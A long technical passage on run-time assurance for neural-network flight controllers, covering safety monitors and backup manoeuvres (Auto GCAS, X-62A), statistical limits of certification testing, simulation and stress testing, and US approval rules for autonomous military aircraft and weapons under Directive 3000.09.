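A higher trigger causes more nuisance activations, in which the system takes over when the pilot or learned controller was about to recover anyway. Suppose a pilot plans to pull out of the dive with the same acceleration. The pilot has to start pulling 62.5 metres above the planned level-off height. With the one-second delay, the monitor interrupts any pull-out planned to level off below 90 metres, and with the extra half-second, any below 115 metres. If 20 practice dives level off at heights spread evenly from 80 to 180 metres, nuisance activations rise from about two to seven.

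Engineers can lower the trigger height by shortening the delay or making the aircraft pull up harder. A 5 g pull with the wings level gives about 39 m/s² of upward acceleration, since 1 g of that supports the aircraft's weight. This cuts the 62.5 metres to about 32.

### The record of Auto GCAS

The US Air Force has used such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on F-16 fighters since 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system predicts the aircraft's path from navigation data, aircraft performance and a digital terrain map. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g at the last moment. The pilot can override it.

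*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains why the system's designers ranked preventing nuisances above recovering the aircraft. A system that keeps interrupting low-level training may lose pilots' trust, and it cannot prevent a crash if they switch it off. A pilot-activated recovery system helped the designers define a nuisance. They then tested the automatic system for 141 flight hours, with about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

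Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. One of the pilots was a student who lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre and came round as the aircraft was recovering. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped to develop the system, had counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved by July 2020. AFRL says in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions.

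The saves are good evidence that an automatic takeover can work in service, even when the pilot can do nothing. They do not establish a success rate, because that would also require a count of the collisions the system should have prevented but did not. The 98% figure is the developer's estimate of what the system can do. Other services are adopting the system, and Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would install it on two types of aircraft.

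The same calculation would protect an aircraft flown by a network, because it uses the aircraft's motion and not the pilot's intentions. But the monitor might have to act far more often. Pilots normally keep away from the ground, whereas a learned controller may constantly fly close to the point where the monitor intervenes if its reward does not favour staying clear. A monitor that fails once in 10,000 activations is much less safe with a controller that triggers it every hour than with a pilot who triggers it once in a career.

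### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight-control software. In December 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began letting learned agents fly it. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the project had made 21 test flights by September 2023.

According to The Air Current, the aircraft's protection system was first proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip things still look bad at first and then slowly improve. The pull-up example shows why, since the aircraft keeps descending for more than 100 metres after the trigger.

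Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents learned to fight in billions of simulated engagements and consistently beat human pilots in simulation. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so the developers added structural limits before the flights. Without those limits, the safety trips could still have protected the aircraft from any overload that the 200 limits covered.

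In September 2023, the X-62A flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) gives speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour and distances as short as 2,000 feet. The two pilots on board never had to take over, and AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* confirms that they did not use the safety switch during the dogfights. The agents may still have reached a limit, because safety trips are automatic. The number of trips would be better evidence of how well the agents flew, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's account does not include it.

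The arrangement also made testing faster. An official quoted by AFRL said a team could change an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. Gray assessed every flight as "low risk", no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying.

The latest reported agents, from Lockheed Martin, practised evading missiles. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and new software that monitored how closely the agents' behaviour in flight matched the simulations.

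These flights show that fixed limits can make it safe to test an unverified controller. They provide less evidence for uncrewed aircraft, such as those in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, because the X-62A's final safeguard is a person in the cockpit. An uncrewed aircraft needs an automatic backup that can keep flying it after the first few seconds. NASA has flight-tested automatic responses to hazards in software built with run-time assurance (Ancel, 2024).

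### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A switch removes all of the learned controller's authority at once, even if a small correction would have been enough. A safety filter instead searches the commands that keep the aircraft safe for the one closest to the controller's request.

Suppose an aircraft must stay above a minimum altitude, and h is its height above that floor. The filter limits the sink rate to 0.1h per second. At 200 metres above the floor, the limit is 20 m/s, so the filter passes a 15 m/s command unchanged but reduces a 50 m/s command to 20 m/s. The limit shrinks as the aircraft descends, so the aircraft can approach the floor but never cross it. This rule is a barrier certificate with h as its function, enforced in flight. The developer also has to check that the aircraft can slow its descent quickly enough to stay within the limit. An aircraft sinking at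 100 m/s, 1,000 metres above the floor, needs an upward acceleration of 10 m/s², half of what the backup in the pull-up example could provide.

Finding the closest safe command can take too much computation for a detailed aircraft model. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, therefore blend the requested command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × requested + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

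Here h is a safety margin. The system simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current situation and uses the smallest margin during it. The constant β sets how early the backup gains influence. If h is in metres and β is 0.01, λ is 0.05 at a margin of 300 metres, 0.37 at 100 metres and 1 at zero. At 100 metres, if the pilot requests 0.5 g and the backup 2 g, the system commands about 1.05 g.

Singletary and colleagues tested this on the X-62A during five flights in September 2024. A human pilot, rather than a learned agent, tried to break limits on altitude, g-force and position. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The system completed all 14 test points and returned control when the pilot steered away from a limit.

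The tests also showed a drawback of leaving the pilot some authority. When the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. Near the altitude floor, the system began to act earlier than necessary. The measured g-force briefly exceeded its limits by a fraction of a g because the real controls responded in more complicated ways than the model assumed. A developer can allow for this by setting the system's limit slightly inside the real one.

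*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a filter with a learned controller, but only in simulation. A network trained by reinforcement learning flew a model of the X-62A towards another aircraft, and the filter provided the evasive commands.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

The monitors described so far check where the aircraft is going. A camera-based network can also fail because its input is unlike its training data, and an out-of-distribution monitor is meant to detect such input. NASA researchers He and Schumann combined run-time monitoring with a network that guides an uncrewed aircraft along the centre of a runway.

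Such a monitor misses some unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on some familiar ones. ODIN, a detector published in 2018, makes a tiny change to each image, rescales the network's scores and rejects the image if the network's confidence is low. In one standard test on small photographs, with the threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of familiar images, ODIN missed 4.3% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 34.7% for a detector that used the network's ordinary confidence score.

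These rates are too high for a flight-deck alarm that acts on every image. At ten images per second, a 5% false-alarm rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average. If 1% of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, the monitor raises about 96 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so five out of six alarms are false. Waiting for several alarms in a row only partly solves the problem, because consecutive frames are not independent.

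Newer detectors do better on such tests, but the results do not apply directly to aircraft. In the ODIN test, the unfamiliar images came from a different collection with different subjects. A runway in unusually low sun looks much more like the training data, so it is probably harder to recognise as unfamiliar. An applicant therefore has to measure both rates under the conditions that matter for its aircraft.

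The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the backup does. A few per flight may be tolerable if each one only removes the runway outline from the pilot's display, but they could leave an uncrewed aircraft short of fuel if each one makes it abandon its landing.

A collision-avoidance network has only a few inputs, so a simple range check can detect values outside its training data. The horizontal research networks were trained on encounters at a single speed, so this check would reject almost every real encounter and be of little use for them.

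Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error, because the network may handle a new runway correctly and fail on a familiar one. The detector is itself statistical, so it can alert the trusted monitor to a problem but cannot replace that monitor.

### When the monitor and the controller share a fault

Suppose the learned controller and the monitor both use an altimeter that reads 40 metres too high. In the pull-up example without the extra margins, the monitor triggers when the aircraft is actually at 72.5 metres. After the one-second delay, only 22.5 metres remain, and the aircraft hits the ground at 40 m/s. Every other part worked as specified, so a single faulty sensor caused the crash. The FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures forbids such a design.

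Designers usually guard against sensor errors by giving the monitor separate sensors and comparing their readings. A radar altimeter measures height above the ground directly, while Auto GCAS calculates it from GPS and a terrain database. If the two disagree, the monitor can use the lower value, though this causes more nuisance activations. With three sensors, it can also usually identify which one is wrong.

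*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a hypothetical level A system that aligns an aircraft with the runway after touchdown. The system has cameras on the nose and both wings. A bird strike on one camera would leave the other two working, but fog would affect all three.

Identical copies of a program share the same faults, as in duplicated flight computers, so a second copy of a network is a poor monitor for the first. The established defence in nuclear power is to use different designs, according to *GURU* (2026). For a learned controller, a separate calculation based on the laws of motion is a better monitor, provided that it does not use the same faulty terrain data.

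### When there is no safe backup

In some situations no manoeuvre works. Suppose an intruder 1,000 metres away turns towards the aircraft and the two close at 400 m/s, so they will meet in 2.5 seconds. If the aircraft accelerates vertically at 20 m/s² after a one-second delay, it moves 22.5 metres, or about 74 feet, in the time left. If the intruder is at the same height, that is less than the 100 feet needed to avoid a near mid-air collision.

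The first remedy is for the monitor to act while an escape is still possible. To do this, it can treat a situation as safe only if the backup would still work after any turn the intruder might plausibly make. This causes more alerts and may prevent useful manoeuvres. Landing is harder still because the aircraft has to approach the ground, and late in a landing it may no longer be able to climb away.

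Sometimes a safe escape exists, but nobody can prove in advance that the backup controller will always find it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation. Before accepting a new command, the system checks that a safe path would remain afterwards. If it finds one, it stores the path; otherwise, it rejects the command and follows the last path it stored. The researchers proved the method safe and used it in simulation to prevent collisions in groups of F-16s flown by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands.

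The aircraft must start with a safe path, and that path stays safe only if the surroundings change as predicted. An intruder that turns unexpectedly can make a stored path unsafe. Run-time assurance cannot remove such cases, so the applicant has to include them in the hazard assessment.

### Repeated switching

A learned controller may repeat the command that caused the takeover as soon as it regains control. In the pull-up example, the backup might level the aircraft off at 40 metres. If the return rule checks only the sink rate, which is now zero, the network regains control and commands another descent. The monitor triggers again, and the aircraft repeatedly descends and levels off just above the ground.

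The standard way to prevent rapid switching between the network and the backup is to make returning control to the network harder than taking it away. The rule might require the aircraft to climb to 300 metres and stay there for ten seconds before the network regains control. The network could still dive each time it regains control, so the aircraft would never complete its task and would eventually run out of fuel. Limiting the number of returns solves this. For example, the backup could keep control after a second takeover and land the aircraft, provided that the developer has built and verified a backup that can land.

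## Testing, simulation and the limits of statistical evidence

The case for run-time assurance depends on how often the learned controller gives a dangerous command and how often the protection around it fails to deal with one. Engineers can measure a rate of one in 1,000 hours by testing, but not the target for the two together, which is one in a billion.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

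e^(−λn)

If λ is high enough to make this probability less than 5%, a test without failures would be surprising. Setting e^(−λn) to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

If a system runs for n hours without a failure, engineers can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n per hour. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that a system with a higher failure rate would have passed the test less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this system's failure rate is below the limit.

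| Failure condition | Allowed rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft flying without pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | About 340 years |

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts worldwide jet traffic at more than 75 million flight hours a year. Even if every jet carried the system, accumulating three billion flight hours would take about 40 years. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

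The rule also assumes that the test hours are independent and resemble the hours in service. Flying a collision-avoidance system for 1,000 hours with no other aircraft nearby hardly tests it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) deals with test results that depend on each other, such as those from consecutive video frames.

### Three ways round the limit that fail

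In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Butler and Finelli then examined three possible shortcuts.

One way to estimate reliability is to extrapolate from the bugs already found. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures and calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because a bug that rarely causes a failure rarely shows up in testing. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data such as defect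 counts. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its explanation that the available methods did not give trustworthy results.

The second shortcut is to run the software faster than real time. Butler and Finelli rejected this for flight controls because these controls process ten or more inputs a second and already use most of their computer's capacity. Faster computers have weakened that objection. At the speeds Christensen and colleagues measured, a desktop processor can produce an hour of collision-avoidance advice in less than 0.2 seconds, so a thousand processors could produce three billion hours in about a week. But the result would depend on how closely the simulated traffic matches real traffic.

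The third shortcut is to combine several less reliable parts that fail independently. Run-time assurance relies on this approach. Engineers can test each part separately, but they cannot confirm by testing that their failures are independent, because measuring how often the parts fail together would again take billions of hours.

### What earlier evidence can add

Authorities do approve software for catastrophic functions after perhaps a thousand test flights. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose an explanation. Reviews and analysis give an authority confidence that the software has no dangerous faults, and software without faults never fails, however long it flies. If p is the probability that the software is fault-free, and q is its probability of failing on each flight if it is not, the probability of n flights without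 a failure is

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

Only the second term shrinks as flights accumulate. Suppose an authority is 99% confident that the software is fault-free and has seen 1,000 flights without a failure. Even with the least favourable value of q, the probability of no failure is about 99.7% over the next 1,000 flights, 99.3% over the next 10,000 and 99% over any number. The authority can therefore approve a small fleet for a few months, then use that experience to justify a larger one. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping.

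For hand-written software, an authority could base p on the record of similar programs developed in the same way, but neural networks have no such record. A runway detector is also known to make mistakes, so nobody can claim that it is fault-free, and the argument has to rest on the system around it. That claim is more plausible for a collision-avoidance network whose errors engineers have found and corrected at every grid point, at least for faults that the table defines.

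*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars. An assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that a safety goal has been met, and the method uses the least favourable probability distribution consistent with that belief.

Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatal event to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million such miles are enough to reach 95%, because the odds only have to roughly double, from 9:1 to 19:1. An assessor who starts at 10% has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

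For an aircraft system, the same 90% confidence that the failure rate is a hundred times better than required would reduce the hours of testing needed from three billion to about 750 million. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would still take about 86 years to accumulate those hours.

### Simulating encounters

Most flight hours contain no traffic conflict, so simulation can save time by starting when two aircraft are already close. An encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft fly near each other, supplies the starting positions and later manoeuvres. One part samples the initial speeds, altitudes and headings, and another samples each change from one moment to the next. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2008) built one such model from radar data to estimate collision risk. According to Katz, Moss and colleagues, the models behind ACAS X used nine months of radar tracks covering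 much of the continental United States.

Engineers run every encounter with and without the system. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) collects results for ACAS Xa and TCAS II. In one set of 75 million encounters, the probability of a near collision was 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS Xa and 4.4 with TCAS, a reduction of 17%. A second set of six million gave a reduction of about 20%. In a third set of 100,000 much more dangerous encounters, the probability fell from 4.1% to 1.9%, a reduction of 54%. The size of the benefit therefore depends on the encounters simulated. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but would not correct errors in the model that generates the encounters.

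The measured benefit of ACAS Xa depends on whether pilots follow its advice. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* found a benefit of 16% to 24% over TCAS when they do. Stroeve argues in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that validation studies have paid too little attention to sensor errors and to differences in how pilots respond.

### Making rare failures common

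Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulation, then corrects the estimated probability for the increase. Suppose a near collision happens only after the intruder turns suddenly, which occurs in one encounter in 10,000. If one such turn in 100 leads to a near collision, the true probability is one in a million per encounter, and ordinary simulation would need a million encounters on average to produce one.

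If engineers make the intruder turn in half of the simulated encounters, one encounter in 200 ends in a near collision. The turn is then 5,000 times as common as in reality, so each near collision counts as 1/5,000 of a case. Dividing 1/200 by 5,000 gives the correct rate of one in a million, with far fewer runs than simulating the turn at its real frequency would need.

The method works well only if the engineers know roughly which conditions are dangerous. If near collisions also happen when the intruder flies straight and levels off late, making turns more common leaves fewer simulations to find those cases. The cross-entropy method reduces this problem by using the results of each round of simulations to adjust the sampling in the next.

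### Searching for failures with a learning agent

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. A reinforcement-learning agent controls the random events in the simulation, which in the ACAS X study were the pilots' manoeuvres when they were not following advice. The agent receives:

- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of the manoeuvre it chose, so unlikely manoeuvres cost more
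- at the end, a bonus if the aircraft had a near collision, or a penalty equal to their closest distance if they did not

The penalty guides the agent towards closer encounters before it has found a failure. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the agent scores higher with two manoeuvres that each have a probability of one in ten than with one manoeuvre that has a probability of one in 10,000. The agent does not need access to the system's internal workings. The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, and the agent controlled the simulation by choosing the seeds for its random number generator.

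The researchers searched for near collisions between two aircraft by simulating 2,000 encounters from each of 100 starting positions, and found them from 18 of those positions. With three aircraft, they found near collisions from 25 of 100 positions. Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft cases.

In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot climbed or descended towards the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft cases, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three followed the same climb rate without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of this problem and was working on it.

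The researchers also searched for encounters that one system handled and the other did not. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and 39 that occurred only with TCAS. ACAS X sometimes did worse because it alerts later, which is also how it avoids unnecessary alerts.

The searches started from positions that were already dangerous, and the agent then chose the worst plausible manoeuvres, so the 18 in 100 figure is not a failure rate. The 82 searches that found nothing do not show that those encounters are safe. The study tested prototypes and assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay.

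### Checking the simulator

Engineers validate a simulator by reproducing real flights in it. They enter the recorded starting positions and pilot actions, then compare the simulated flight paths and advice with the recorded ones. Katz, Moss and colleagues report that the ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two test campaigns. The team used the data to correct and validate its simulation tools, and found several performance problems.

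Such a comparison reveals consistent differences much better than rare ones. Suppose the simulator issues alerts one second too early on average, and individual alerts vary by about two seconds. With 279 encounters, engineers can measure the average to within about a quarter of a second, which is enough to notice the error. But if the simulator is badly wrong in one encounter in 1,000, there is a 76% chance that none of the 279 will show it. Test pilots also have to keep a safe distance, so engineers cannot use the flights to check the simulator in the close encounters that matter most.

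Ordinary operations reveal other gaps. Airline pilots flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, and the evaluation led to changes in its traffic warnings and in how it tracks other aircraft. Another such gap caused the X-62A to briefly exceed g-force limits.

Differences between a simulator and the real system are more dangerous when the controller is learned. If a simulated aircraft rolls faster than the real one, a controller trained in that simulator may learn to turn too late. Testing it in the same simulator will not reveal the mistake. Testers can instead run the controller in an independently written simulator, or vary the roll rate and other uncertain values and see whether its performance drops sharply.

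### Can sampling certify a neural network?

In April 2026, Levy and Perl proposed certifying AI systems statistically in *Bounding the Black Box*. An authority would first publish a maximum failure probability and the range of disturbances that the system must tolerate. The developer would then measure the system against both:

1. Choose correctly classified inputs at random, such as images of pedestrians.
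2. Make many small random changes to each one and record the highest score that the network gives to a wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution.
4. Use that distribution to calculate the probability that a wrong answer's score crosses the failure threshold.
5. Average the results over all the inputs and add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

Levy and Perl illustrate this with a car's emergency braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They give no measured failure rate or sample size, but note that a developer can calculate the sample size in advance. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs. At a million images per second, testing would take 73,000 years. The limit is also per hour, and a camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If one wrong image could cause a failure,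 the limit per image would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

A more realistic test set of ten million images gives a margin of about one in 2,000. If the developer counts errors and finds none, an exact calculation gives an upper limit on the error rate of about one in two million per image. Both figures hold only if the images are independent and represent real use.

The normal distribution in step 4 can produce much smaller probabilities, but only by extrapolation. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a score six standard deviations from the average, while a thousand samples rarely extend much beyond three. Another distribution can look normal in a few hundred samples and still have tens of thousands of times more probability than the normal distribution beyond six standard deviations. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the scores are not normal, and that sampling can miss a narrow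 but catastrophic weakness.

The proposal is more useful for functions with modest targets, or for comparing versions of a network. Its first stage is useful whatever method follows, because the authority must state the acceptable risk before anyone sees the results.

### Evidence from service and shadow operation

Jets collide in mid-air about once every 650 million flight hours, according to Katz, Moss and colleagues. At today's traffic, that is roughly one collision every nine years, which is far too rare to show within a decade whether a new system has made flying safer. Authorities therefore study more frequent events. Whenever TCAS or ACAS X issues an instruction to manoeuvre, it broadcasts a report, and analysts combine these reports with surveillance data to find unnecessary or unsuitable instructions.

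Operational records need enough detail to support a safety assessment. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor whose log counts failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers. They show that assessors can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such a log even when they try to be cautious.

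In shadow operation, the system records what it would do during normal flights but controls nothing. A thousand aircraft would log about three million hours in a year. If the system made no dangerous errors in that time, the rule of three would give an upper bound on their rate of one per million hours, with 95% confidence. That bound is low enough for a major failure condition but not for a hazardous one.

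Someone still has to decide whether each recorded output was an error. If the system advised nothing and the aircraft passed safely, the flight shows that no advice was needed. If it advised a climb and the pilot flew level, nobody knows what would have happened if the aircraft had climbed. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty for a monitor that intervenes, since a safe stop does not prove that braking was necessary. Engineers have to simulate the alternative, so shadow evidence partly depends on the simulator it was meant to check. Later outputs are also less informative, because they respond to a flight path that the system would already have changed.

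### After a software update

The rule of three applies to one unchanged system, so strictly an update resets the count to zero. Discarding the old evidence is wasteful if the change is small, but keeping all of it is unsafe, particularly for a neural network, because retraining can alter its behaviour on any input.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles a new version of a car needs when the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatal event. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs none. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor no longer has 90% confidence in the new version itself, only a weaker belief about how it compares with the old one.

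Past evidence can also count for less when an unchanged system moves to new conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has handled 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, the winter record replaces only about 120 summer scenarios.

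Simulated evidence is much easier to renew after a system changes. During 15 months of tuning, ACAS X's developers repeatedly changed the logic and simulated its performance again. A team can also run adaptive stress testing on the old and new versions together to look for encounters in which only the new one fails. Any such encounter is direct evidence against the claim that the update is no worse than the old version.

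## Approving autonomous military aircraft and weapons

Civil aircraft need approval from an authority that neither builds nor operates them. Armed forces approve their own aircraft and weapons, and they split the work among offices that look at different risks. In the United States, an armed uncrewed aircraft may have to go through five kinds of assessment:

| Assessment | Question | Who judges it | Main evidence |
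|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness | Can it take off, fly and land safely within its limits? | The airworthiness authority of the service that flies it | Compliance with criteria taken from MIL-HDBK-516C |
| Weapon safety | Could a weapon arm, launch or explode at the wrong moment? | Safety boards in each service | Hazard analysis and safety tests |
| Operational testing | Does it work for ordinary crews in realistic combat conditions? | Each service's test organisation, with a Pentagon office overseeing major programmes | Trials and simulation |
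| Legal review | Is the weapon lawful in its intended use? | Military and Pentagon lawyers | The design, the intended use and test results |
| Senior review | Can people exercise enough judgement over its use of force? | Three senior Pentagon officials | The evidence listed in Directive 3000.09 |

An uncrewed aircraft could meet every airworthiness criterion and still fire at an ambulance, because airworthiness engineers do not assess how it chooses targets.

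MIL-HDBK-516C lists airworthiness criteria for structures, engines, flight controls, software and other parts of an aircraft. Each programme picks the criteria that apply and agrees with the airworthiness authority how to show compliance. For an uncrewed aircraft, developers can leave out the criteria for ejection seats, but they have to show what the aircraft does when it loses its radio link. This flexibility allows for learned software, though the developer still has to propose convincing evidence for it.

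Military approval also lets an official accept a risk that engineers cannot reduce enough, which civil certification normally does not allow. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, engineers rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, and more senior officials must accept the higher risks. Accepting such risks makes sense for an organisation that sends people into combat, but it works only if the official receives an honest estimate of the risk.

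The same standard grades software by how much control it has. If software can kill someone by its own action, the team must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Code analysis reveals little about a neural network, but the standard does not require it if another controller has to complete each dangerous command and independent safeguards cover every hazard. A learned controller is therefore easier to approve as part of a run-time assurance system than by itself.

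### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on weapons that choose their own targets. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile sent against a particular formation of tanks is semi-autonomous because the formation is a specific group. A model of tank is not a specific group, so a missile sent to find and attack any tank of that model is autonomous.

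The directive bans neither kind. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 text, told reporters that it set requirements but did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). He called the update to the 2012 directive "not a major policy change".

Autonomous weapons need senior approval twice unless they are exempt. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering review the project with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that:

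- the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force"
- the weapon stays within the time and area its operators intend, and otherwise stops or asks for more instructions
- the design and the way of using it account for risks to anything that is not a target
- the team has planned adequate tests, and lawyers have made a preliminary review

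Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research, and the officials look for results instead of plans. They need test evidence, trained operators, a completed legal review and a way to monitor changes in the weapon's data and surroundings. They also need proof that the developers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Civil authorities, by contrast, prefer learned software that stays fixed in service.

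Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so a service can fly prototypes for years before the second review.

The directive's testing rules apply regardless of how the Pentagon buys the weapon. Developers have to verify and validate hardware and software, test repeatedly against cyber attack, and look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when parts interact. Realistic operational tests must include opponents who adapt. Tests must also show that any AI is robust "according to design requirements", which leaves open whether those requirements suit the battlefield. The directive does not call for formal proof, although a team could offer one as part of its verification.

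The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and unintended engagements at "acceptable levels", but it sets no pass mark. It notes that keeping unintended engagements to acceptable levels does not mean avoiding risk by never engaging a target. The under secretary for research must oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. An outsider cannot tell from the directive whether a weapon that attacks the wrong object once in 1,000 engagements would pass.

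### Changes after testing

Once a weapon has passed its first operational tests, the team must check that each later change has not weakened critical safety features. The directive places particular emphasis on operating states and the transitions between them.

Suppose a weapon can search, track, ask permission, attack or return to base. An update that lets it go straight from tracking to attacking adds a transition between these states, and under the directive such a change may require new operational tests of the whole system. Model checking is useful here because it can prove that, in a model of the software, no sequence of states leads to an attack without permission.

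Retraining the target-recognition network is harder to classify because it adds no states or transitions but may change which objects the weapon tracks. The team must still test the safety features. A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, and the directive does not specify how much retraining is substantial.

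### Which weapons avoid the senior review

The directive exempts four groups from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, vehicles or ships from sudden or mass attacks, and that engage equipment rather than people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging equipment
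- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by disabling its electronics

Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. The exemption for defending bases is reasonable because an operator may have only seconds to respond to a missile salvo. But it would cover a supervised air-defence battery much like those involved in the Patriot losses of 2003, so exempt weapons are not necessarily low-risk.

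In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the directive's section on verification and testing.

The definition of semi-autonomous depends on a weapon's intended use, not its capabilities. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons able to act fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous solely because of doctrine and policy. The directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its exemption without approval. Even so, two identical weapons could get very different scrutiny because their written instructions differ, and instructions are much easier to change than a design.

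Unarmed aircraft are outside the directive altogether. A reconnaissance drone that chooses its own route needs airworthiness approval but no senior review.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, though it could have issued one internally. The 2023 version is therefore still the best public guide, and nobody outside the government can say whether the rewrite will require more testing or less.

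The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make advanced models available without delay. But it also requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" of AI systems, and asks for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for White House review. They need to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so developers outside the classified system may never see them.

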